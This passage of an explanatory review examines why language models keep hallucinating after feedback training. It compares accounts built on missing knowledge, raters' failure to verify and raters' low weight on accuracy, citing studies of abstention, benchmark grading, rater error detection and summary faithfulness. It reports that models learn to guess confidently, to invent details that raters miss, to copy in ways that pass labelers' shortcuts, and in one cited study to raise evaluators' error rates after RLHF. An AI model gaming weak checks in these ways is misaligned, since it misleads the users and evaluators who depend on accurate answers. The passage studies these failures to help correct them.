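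Defenders of the knowledge account could reply that a model only has information if it can extract it from the input. But then they could explain away any closed-domain error as a failure of extraction. To keep the account testable, they would have to predict where extraction fails, for instance that it fails more often in a forty-page report than in a three-sentence news item. Raters also miss more errors in a forty-page report, so this prediction wouldn't distinguish the knowledge account from one based on which errors raters catch.

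### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

Missing knowledge explains why a model can't give the bridge's opening year, but not why it gives a wrong year instead of abstaining. Schulman believed that models can tell whether they know something. If he was right, they could learn to abstain when they don't know the answer.

Models differ in how often they abstain when they know nothing about the subject. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, using a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-instruct. Differences in knowledge of the species can't explain that range, because no model could have known anything about them. The models differed in size, data and training, so the comparison doesn't identify the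 cause.

One possible explanation is the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found in 2025 that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth could give partial credit for abstentions.

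OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A developer choosing by accuracy would prefer o4-mini. If each right answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

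The graders in these benchmarks have the correct answers, so the effort of checking isn't the obstacle. They recognize nearly every error, but they score an error no lower than an abstention. If feedback training scores answers the same way, better-informed raters won't be enough to stop the guessing.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would abstain more sensibly if the question stated how errors would count. They gave four frontier models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, stating the rule raised every model's average score. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

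The models had received no extra training, so they must already have had some ability to pick out their doubtful answers. But this ability was limited. When the penalty stated in the question was 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by always abstaining. Schulman's belief that models know what they know was therefore only partly right for these models.

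### A better reward has to catch the guesses

Schulman suggested having models cite the sources of their answers and training them with a reward that penalizes made-up answers more heavily. Goldberg explained that reinforcement learning should help because the model produces its own answers, and made-up ones, which are usually wrong, get bad scores in the long run. He proposed very high scores for right answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. He expected this to be hard to get right because a model that never produces "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. Supervised training may have to introduce the phrase first, and the model may then overuse it.

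Kang and colleagues tried two rewards on Llama 2 7B. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right had an expected reward of $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$. One also gave −3 for abstaining, which made answering better than abstaining whenever $p$ was above 0. The other gave 0 for abstaining, so answering was better only when $p$ was above 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed under the first reward and increasingly abstained under the second.

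These rewards came from known correct answers. Suppose instead that they come from a rater who catches a wrong answer with probability $d$ and otherwise scores it +2, as if it were right. This is an illustration and not a measured case. The expected reward for answering becomes

$$2 - 5(1-p)\,d$$

while abstaining still earns 0. If the rater catches 80% of wrong answers, answering pays when $p$ is above 0.5. If the rater catches fewer than 40%, answering always pays, even when the model has no chance of being right. A model that could tell perfectly well that it didn't know the bridge's opening date would still learn to invent one.

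A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can only guess, and feedback training teaches it to abstain instead only if guesses are detected when answers are scored. Schulman's remedy therefore depends on the same condition that the verification-failure account emphasizes. Goldberg assumed that made-up answers would score badly, but raters who can't check open-domain answers may not penalize made-up ones. On one reading of the InstructGPT results, RLHF made hallucination worse.

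Even with correct labels, a reward model may fail to penalize a guess, because it has gaps in its knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score biographies and film and book plot summaries. An automatic fact-checker labeled the training texts for both, giving +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. One reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that the reward model could not assess, and it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. The other learned from texts by Llama 2 7B, the model that the researchers were training. Unfamiliar claims in those texts were mostly false, and the reward model learned to score them low.

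| Training of Llama 2 7B | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 texts | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B texts | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the more cautious reward model, it described a series of short films featuring puppets.

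Goldberg proposed having a language model compare each answer with one written by a person. The scorer then has a text to check against, while the model being trained still has to answer from memory. If training with this scorer reduced hallucinations, missing knowledge couldn't have been their only cause.

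## The view that raters give factual errors too little weight even when they can check

According to the low-weight account, hallucination persists after feedback training because raters penalize factual errors too little even when they can check them. Suppose a rater has the news item about the Harlow Street bridge, which gives no opening date, and a summary saying that the bridge opened in 1931. The rater may skim the item and never look for the date, or may notice that the date is missing and still choose that summary because it is fuller.

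In the toy model, a rater who notices the date but doesn't mind it has a small $b$, the penalty for a noticed invention. A rater who skims has a small $d$, just like one who has no article at all. What differs is the reason for not noticing. As an illustration, suppose a rater checks a claim only when

$$p\,w > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $w$ is how much catching an error matters to the rater, and $c$ is the checking cost. If the verification-failure account is right, raters skip checks because $c$ is high. If the low-weight account is right, they skip even cheap checks because $w$ is low, and for the same reason they forgive the errors they do find.

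With $a$ at 0.5, the inventing output wins this share of comparisons:

| Penalty for a noticed invention | Raters notice 10% | Raters notice 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Small ($b = 0.5$) | 61% | 52% |
| Large ($b = 3$) | 57% | 19% |

If raters notice 10% of the invented facts in answers written without a source article and 80% of those in summaries of a short article, but penalize the ones they notice only slightly, the output with invented facts still gets the higher rating in both cases. Feedback training would then encourage both open-domain and closed-domain hallucination, and the closed-domain kind only slightly less.

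Developers can lower the penalty for factual errors themselves, as when the InstructGPT researchers had labelers put helpfulness before truthfulness. Raters may also just like longer outputs. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators usually preferred the higher-quality output of a pair. The researchers then rewrote the lower-quality outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference was associated with length.

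### What overall ratings respond to

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared the errors in chatbot responses with the overall scores that people gave them. They collected 900 outputs, some written by four language models and some by people. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on a specification, or instructions for everyday tasks. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

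The two most relevant of the ten error types are factuality and inconsistency. A factuality error was a false statement, whatever the prompt said, and workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. An inconsistency error misrepresented or changed information from the prompt. This second type is close to closed-domain hallucination but narrower, because it doesn't clearly cover information that an output merely adds.

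The researchers then modeled the overall score as

$$\text{score} \approx k - \sum_i w_i e_i$$

where $k$ is a constant, $e_i$ records whether the output contained error type $i$, and $w_i$ is the expected drop in score when it did. They used lasso regression, a method that shrinks weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Six of the ten types kept a weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factuality and inconsistency errors lowered it much less. The types that dropped out each occurred in under 1% of outputs, so their zero weights mean little.

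The low weight on inconsistency is the more striking result, because the raters had the prompt in front of them. But each weight combines how often raters noticed an error with how much they minded it. A weight of about 0.2 could mean that a fifth of raters noticed the error and took off a full point, or that all of them noticed it and took off a fifth of a point.

The error marks also varied in reliability. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.94 for refusal but 0.64 for factuality. Hosking and colleagues thought this was because refusals are obvious, while finding a factual error takes much more effort. Unreliable marks make an error type look less important than it is, because they record the output's actual errors less accurately.

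Annotators also did not fully separate one error type from another. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed them an output a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its accuracy did not depend on the prompt. They may have decided the response was bad and assumed it contained errors.

Raters seem to give errors more weight when they have a checklist. The overall scores from annotators who also marked errors followed almost every error type more closely than the scores from the group without a checklist. Part of that difference could come from people keeping their own answers consistent.

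### Errors that raters missed when asked to find them

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 outputs, adding hidden instructions that made the models write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors. The researchers carefully annotated 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true rates. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these shares of outputs:

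| Style | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers | Factuality: crowdworkers | Factuality: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In text generated with no style instruction, crowdworkers marked inconsistency errors at a third of the researchers' rate and factual errors at about a fifth. In assertive text, they marked both at around a tenth of the researchers' rate. These ratios are only rough detection rates, because crowdworkers may have marked some correct statements as errors and the researchers' 300 outputs covered five styles, or about 60 each.

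These workers were looking for errors and had no reason to trade accuracy against anything else, so they overlooked the errors rather than excusing them. They did somewhat better on inconsistency than on factuality, as the verification-failure account predicts, but the difference nearly disappeared in cautious text. Even with the prompt on screen, they missed most inconsistencies in ordinary and assertive text.

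The raters also worked fast. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay in their experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read the prompt and both outputs, look up facts, and answer questions about several error types.

The study used only crowdworkers, so it can't show how much weight trained raters give to factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suggested that training and paying a selected group of annotators might partly fix the problem, but they did not test this. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were far fewer and more closely managed. They might have caught more errors, or they might have followed their instructions and let helpfulness outweigh the errors they caught.

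### Missing an error or forgiving it

Researchers can tell whether raters miss factual errors or notice and forgive them by asking about accuracy alone. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, some with planted factual errors or language mistakes, at lengths of about 50 or 100 words. Raters compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

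Crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study seem to have missed factual errors by skimming, rather than noticed and forgiven them. They rated 100-word answers with several major factual errors at 1025 and correct 50-word answers at 970, which means the long, wrong answer would win 58% of the time. That gap alone could reflect a low weight on accuracy. But when asked to judge only accuracy, crowdworkers rated the short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955. They had barely noticed the errors, even though some were easy to spot without a source document, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

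Twenty expert raters, all with at least a master's degree, did penalize major errors, rating the long answers that contained them at 892 and the short correct answers at 1029. They were more lenient about a single minor error, such as an invented name. A correct long answer would beat one with a minor error 63% of the time by their accuracy ratings, but only 54% by their overall ratings. Some experts may therefore have noticed the error and let it pass. But they judged only 200 comparisons across the twelve versions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

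People do penalize errors when the two answers are otherwise alike. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two long factual answers to each of 100 prompts, then changed one to three facts, such as names, numbers or dates, in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties on average, and when they picked a winner, they chose the more accurate answer 77% of the time.

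The altered answers had no extra detail to make them attractive, so $a$ is about zero. Even if the annotators noticed every error, the toy model needs a total penalty of at least 1.2 to produce this result, since $\log(0.77/0.23) \approx 1.2$. These annotators therefore gave errors more weight than the small penalty of 0.5, unless each of two or three errors added its own penalty.

Raters may give a false sentence less weight when the rest of a summary is right. Faithfulness benchmarks usually treat a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human annotators follow that rule. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the human label for each whole summary with the lowest and the average of its sentence judgements. For a three-sentence summary with one false sentence,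 the lowest is 0 and the average is 0.67.

On two of the benchmarks, the human labels followed the average more closely whichever model judged the sentences. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. Zhang and colleagues also looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. In one benchmark, where summaries averaged only about two sentences, these made up 40% of the summaries labeled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of the rejected sentences there and confirmed 22 as errors. In the other three benchmarks, the share was between 2% and 14%. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the annotators overlooked these sentences or thought them too minor to matter.

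### How cheap it is to check a document

The low-weight account depends on checks being quick. They clearly are for the three-sentence item about the bridge. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) measured how long they take for longer documents. The researchers planted wrong names and negations in summaries of science fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words. Annotators judged single clauses, half of them altered, and were right 93% of the time. They took a median of 41 seconds per clause, and 116 seconds for each of the first five, while they were still getting to know the story.

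So people can catch most planted errors in a fairly long document if they work through the summary clause by clause. But checking twenty clauses at 41 seconds each takes nearly 14 minutes. Annotators in *JudgmentBench* spent a median of 1.9 minutes on a comparison. The tasks were different, but nobody could check two long summaries in that time as carefully as Krishna and colleagues' annotators did.

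Annotators also agreed less when they judged a whole summary at once. Their faithfulness scores for the same story summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100, compared with 6.8 when they judged every clause and the researchers averaged the results. Feedback training usually relies on judgements of whole outputs.

Most of the time spent checking goes to searching. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) found that locating the relevant evidence took annotators longer than any other part of the work. Krishna and colleagues highlighted passages that might support each clause, which made annotators faster on the first few clauses but no more accurate. Annotators reported that they had to search most thoroughly when a clause was wrong, because no highlighted passage could show that the support was missing. An invented date therefore takes longer to check than a true one, because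 the rater has to read the whole article to be sure the date isn't there, instead of stopping on finding it.

Checking a summary against a whole book takes far longer. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a recent novel to check five summaries of it. The work took about 11 hours per book, or more than five minutes per claim, including time to write reasons and find quotations. Refuting half of the false claims required indirect reasoning rather than pointing to a direct statement in the book.

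When documents are short, the amount of reading can't explain so many missed errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used amateur stories averaging 767 words, with three machine-written summaries of each. Four workers on each of two platforms judged whether the 96 summaries were consistent with the stories, and a summary passed on a platform if at least three of its four workers approved it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, freelancers on Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers, doing the same task, passed 45%.

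Subbiah and colleagues combined several methods of checking and concluded that 60 of the 96 summaries contained errors, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had rejected about three. Everyone had the same stories, so this is some of the best evidence that raters skip checks they could make. It doesn't prove that raters give errors too little weight, because the groups may have differed in reading skill as well as effort.

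Even careful readers missed many of the errors. Three Upwork freelancers judged the summaries sentence by sentence and agreed almost perfectly, but they found only 35 of the 60 faulty summaries. They missed mistakes that were obvious once someone pointed them out. In one summary, for example, the same man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story one man rejects her and his husband insults her.

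Raters can miss flaws even with unlimited time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had labelers list every flaw they could find in summaries that covered one aspect of a passage. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeler had deliberately made hard to detect. Labelers found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they could consult eight criticisms from a language model. The researchers had told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have encouraged skimming.

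The criticisms also lowered the labelers' ratings. Unaided labelers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Labelers shown the criticisms found flaws in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. They evidently minded flaws once they knew about them, but most of the additional flaws were omissions, so this is weaker evidence that they minded false statements.

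Raters who can't find support quickly may also penalize true statements. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short highlights based on longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers had marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the source.

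### Observations that tell the two accounts apart

Much of this evidence also fits the verification-failure account. When raters miss errors about long passages, or subtle errors that even careful readers miss, the difficulty of checking explains this at least as well as a low weight on accuracy does.

Wen and colleagues paid 35 evaluators $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. When the reward model was trained on evaluations of similar answers, RLHF raised the evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. When it was trained on general chat preferences, the rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they hadn't simply put in less effort. They had no reason to value anything above correctness, so giving accuracy too little weight is a poor explanation for their mistakes.

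Skimming is harder to classify, since a rater may skim because checking takes too long or because accuracy matters little to them. Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping the documents the same and changing the reward for accuracy. If the same Mechanical Turk workers caught many more errors in 767-word stories once they earned a bonus for each catch, their earlier misses would have reflected the low weight they gave to accuracy. If they still missed the errors, the cause would be the difficulty of the task or the workers' lack of skill. Subbiah and colleagues compared workers on two platforms, which changes too many things at once to separate these causes.

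Showing raters the error would test more directly whether they forgive it. A rater who chose the summary with the 1931 date could see the relevant lines of the article, with a note that they give no date, and then choose again. A rater who switches had missed the error, while one who keeps their choice had given it too little weight. Collecting accuracy ratings and overall preferences from the same people would serve a similar purpose, given enough expert comparisons to settle the question that Wu and Aji's small sample left open.

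The accounts' predictions for trained models differ most when the document is short and the model's errors are obvious. Raters can easily check for such errors, so feedback training should remove most of them if raters care about accuracy. If raters give accuracy too little weight, many of these errors should remain, even in models that can copy the right fact from the text.

The two accounts also imply different remedies. In the toy model, making facts easier to check helps little if the penalty for errors stays small, and raising the penalty helps mainly where raters notice most invented claims. So if low weight is the main problem in both closed and open domains, stricter instructions to raters should reduce closed-domain errors much more than open-domain ones.

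## Whether human feedback made summaries more faithful to their source

Researchers trained summarizers on human comparisons before they trained chat models that way. The raters always had the source text, which was short, typically a Reddit post or news article of a few hundred words. The results therefore show how many errors remain after feedback training when raters can check for them fairly easily.

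### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers read a text and picked the best of four summaries. They were instructed to treat a summary as bad if it included information that wasn't in the text or, for news, a quotation that didn't appear word for word in the article.

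The researchers then read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only supported statements:

| Model | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Feedback training only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then feedback training | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

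Feedback training alone cut the number of inaccurate summaries by 83% on Reddit and 96% on news. But the model did this by copying from the source, since a copied sentence usually stays true. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

Feedback training improved accuracy much less when it started from the supervised model. Inaccurate summaries fell from 22 to 19 out of 30 on Reddit and from 11 to 10 out of 30 on news, and with so few summaries these differences could easily be due to chance. This version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Otherwise it paraphrased, and it often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences.

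The starting model probably mattered because labelers can only reward what a model produces. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences from the source, and those summaries were accurate, so the labelers' choices reinforced copying. The supervised model had learned from human-written summaries to use its own words, which gave labelers fewer copied sentences to choose. The penalty for drifting from the starting model would also have discouraged a switch to copying.

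Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the model copied because copying is the easiest way to be accurate and because they had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. These reasons don't explain why labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, because recognizing a sentence from the article is quicker than working out whether a paraphrase means the same thing.

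The labelers' judgements also differed from the researchers'. When two researchers chose among four summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one about 60% of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed less than half the time.

This experiment supports the verification-failure account's prediction that training will favor outputs that pass the shortcuts raters use to judge them. It offers little evidence that the labelers could catch a false paraphrase, because feedback hardly improved the model that paraphrased. It also can't show how much the labelers cared about accuracy, because they favored copied summaries, which were usually the accurate ones.

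### Closer supervision of the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling the following year. They trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by skipping checks. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a sample of paired comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

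The project collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers then rated summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four, but their largest gain was in coverage, which measures how much of the post's important information a summary includes. Labelers gave 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries a perfect overall score, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart.

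Copying doesn't explain the improvement in the larger model. After feedback training, the share of two-word sequences in its summaries that also appeared in the source fell from 48.9% to 46.0% on Reddit posts, and from 56.9% to 51.2% on news articles, which the model had not been trained to summarize. The smaller model did copy slightly more after feedback training. Unlike GPT-2, the larger model got better accuracy ratings without copying more. Better labeling may have helped, but this model was also more than eight times as large as GPT-2.

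The instructions to labelers may partly explain why coverage improved more than accuracy. They listed six qualities of a good summary in descending order of weight. Accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. Overall ratings also followed coverage closely across models.

One comparison shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage. A woman planning her wedding wrote that shopping for a dress without her own mother might make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. She also described problems with her bridal party. One summary covered both subjects but included the false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate about her fear of crying but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers selected this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't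 show how often labelers accept an error for better coverage.

A reward model can also reward an invented detail that a person could easily catch. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories and added the question "What should I do?", although people on that forum aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger one. About two thirds of the training posts came from relationship forums, where such a question would often be faithful to the post, so the smaller model may have learned to reward the question wherever it appeared.

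### Rewarding support from the source

Ziegler and colleagues warned against relying on the same workforce to train and evaluate a model, because the model may learn to exploit the labelers' habits. Roit and colleagues instead used an entailment classifier to compare summaries. This is a model that judges whether one text follows from another. They also used the classifier as a reward.

They started with T5, a Google language model, which they had fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries. They then trained it by reinforcement learning. Added up over a whole summary, the reward was

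$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y) - \alpha\log\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that document $x$ supports summary $y$. Its logarithm is $-0.01$ when the probability is 0.99 and $-2.3$ when it is 0.1. The second term penalizes drift from the supervised model, as in ordinary RLHF. The constant $\alpha$ was 0.1 or 0.2. The first term does not reward usefulness, so the drift penalty has to preserve the model's existing summarizing skills.

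The researchers compared this model with published summaries from Stiennon's feedback-trained model. The entailment score is the share of summaries that the classifier labeled as following from their source. They also reported Q², an automatic measure that generates questions from a summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. All three models had trained on Reddit posts, so the news articles tested how well their training transferred.

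| Model | Reddit: entailment | Reddit: Q² | Reddit: length | News: entailment | News: Q² | News: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised T5 | 94.1% | 74.3 | 27.7 | 92.5% | 69.5 | 30.1 |
| Human feedback (Stiennon) | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37.1 | 91.5% | 70.4 | 32.7 |
| T5 with classifier reward | 99.4% | 77.6 | 26.6 | 95.0% | 71.1 | 28.2 |

The effect of Stiennon's feedback training on the entailment score is unknown, because the table doesn't include the supervised model from which that training started. The first two rows have nearly the same score, but they don't show one model before and after feedback. Roit and colleagues described Stiennon's model as based on T5, whereas Stiennon and colleagues described their models as similar to GPT-3.

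Length also makes the comparison harder. On Reddit, the feedback-trained model's summaries were 34% longer than those of the supervised T5, which gave them more opportunities to include an error. As a rough correction, suppose every word has the same independent chance of making a summary fail. The failure rate per word is then

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{entailment score})}{\text{length}}$$

On Reddit, the supervised model has 0.22 failures per hundred words and the feedback-trained model has 0.15, about 31% fewer. On news, the rates are 0.26 and 0.27. After accounting for length, the feedback-trained model could therefore have an advantage on Reddit, but probably not on news.

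The classifier-rewarded model failed on only 0.6% of Reddit posts, so the supervised model's 5.9% failure rate left room for improvement. However, the same classifier was used for both the reward and the evaluation, which favors the classifier-rewarded model. On Q², that model scored higher than the supervised model by 3.2 points on Reddit and 1.6 on news.

Human ratings confirm that the classifier reward helped, though only on XSum, the set of BBC articles and journalists' summaries that Maynez and colleagues had studied. Eleven trained workers rated summaries of 100 articles, with three ratings for each summary, and rejected any that departed even slightly from the article. They judged 27.3% of the supervised model's summaries to be supported. The share rose to 39.0% with the classifier reward and the stronger drift penalty, and to 56.6% with the weaker penalty. The workers also found the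 summaries from the model with the weaker penalty more concise and better at capturing the main point.

The classifier was much more lenient than the workers, giving the supervised model an entailment score of 63.9% and the best classifier-rewarded model 94.7%. Summaries of Reddit posts could therefore score near-perfectly and still contain many errors. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that even the best automatic detectors were only about 50% accurate on a set of difficult summaries. These were selected because popular detectors disagreed on them, so the detectors would do better on ordinary summaries.

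### What the classifier changed and what it missed

Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label had changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or time. In 13, it had replaced something specific with a broader description. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". Leaving out a detail, like abstaining from a question, avoids the risk of getting it wrong. The smallest model left out too much, producing summaries half as long as the references.

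At least two of the three raters still rejected 39 of the best model's 100 summaries, and 28 of these contained small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. One summary identified Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it had learned them from its own training data. The researchers concluded that their method can't correct errors that the classifier doesn't detect. The verification-failure account proposes the same mechanism, but with a human rater instead of a classifier.

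A more attentive rater might produce a more faithful summarizer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human feedback with feedback from a large language model. They trained one version of a small PaLM 2 model on the human comparisons from Stiennon's project and another on a larger model's choices between the same kinds of summary. Before each choice, the larger model generated an explanation of which summary was better in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

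In some cases, the version trained on human feedback invented plausible details when the version trained on AI feedback did not. For instance, it gave a Reddit poster's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The version trained on AI feedback made errors too. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the poster hadn't asked that, much like the invented question that Stiennon's smaller reward model favored.

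In a blind ranking of 70 examples, people found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence between the human-feedback and AI-feedback versions. The ranking didn't include the supervised model, so it can't show whether either kind of feedback improved accuracy. People preferred both versions to the supervised model overall, choosing the human-feedback version 73% of the time and the AI-feedback version 71%.

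### Learning to invent from example summaries

Human-written summaries can themselves teach a model to add unsupported facts. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets. They compared GPT-3 with versions that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Some summaries came from a bare instruction, while for others the prompt also contained five articles with their reference summaries. For the largest models, workers judged these shares of summaries to be faithful:

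| Prompt | CNN/Daily Mail: GPT-3 | CNN/Daily Mail: instruction-tuned | XSum: GPT-3 | XSum: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 76% | 99% | 80% | 97% |
| Five example summaries | 99% | 98% | 69% | 77% |

Instruction tuning seems to have made summaries much more faithful when the model received only an instruction. But GPT-3, which lacked this tuning, often produced irrelevant text instead of following the instruction. With five examples, it caught up with the instruction-tuned models on CNN/Daily Mail, so much of the gap on that dataset came from GPT-3 not doing the task properly.

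On XSum, the examples made both models less faithful. Workers judged only 37% of XSum's reference summaries to be faithful, and using five of these summaries as examples lowered the instruction-tuned model's faithfulness score from 97% to 77%. The model had the article to summarize both with and without the examples, and its parameters didn't change. This supports Schulman's argument that imitating better-informed writers leads a model to make things up.

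The comparison is a poor test of human feedback because developers can tune models to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, and Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had to infer the training from the models' names. The highest scores may also be inflated, since Mechanical Turk workers in the *STORYSUMM* experiment approved nearly every summary, including most of the faulty ones. The workers in this study were more selective, rejecting most of the XSum references. Copying may have raised scores here too, since the best instruction-tuned model paraphrased much less often than freelance writers did.

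A similar pattern appears in Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, BART, an older model fine-tuned on reference summaries, scored 61.9 on XSum, while LLaMA 3.2, which was given only an instruction instead, scored 86.1. The gap was much smaller on Reddit, at 84.9 against 91.4. LLaMA had already been through RLHF, but it was also larger and newer and hadn't learned to imitate XSum's references, so we can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributed.

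The method of choosing words made an even larger difference. BART scored 61.9 on XSum when it searched for a highly probable summary and 19.2 when it sampled each word at random. Roit and colleagues used search for their supervised model and sampling for their classifier-rewarded model, which still did better despite the less favorable method.

### Training on faithfulness alone

Ye and colleagues argue that existing preference datasets often overlook factual errors, even when the instructions mention them, because raters judge overall quality.

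Their alternative doesn't need human raters. The model writes two similarly worded summaries of the same document, and two automatic measures score each for factual consistency. If the measures rank the two summaries differently, the researchers discard the pair. They train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs. Because the summaries in each pair are so alike, the model has little to learn from them except the factual difference. The method improved factual consistency in all four models the researchers trained, from BART to a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

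Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, created pairs by inserting errors into good summaries and trained Qwen2.5 models to prefer the originals. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model size (parameters) | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
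| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

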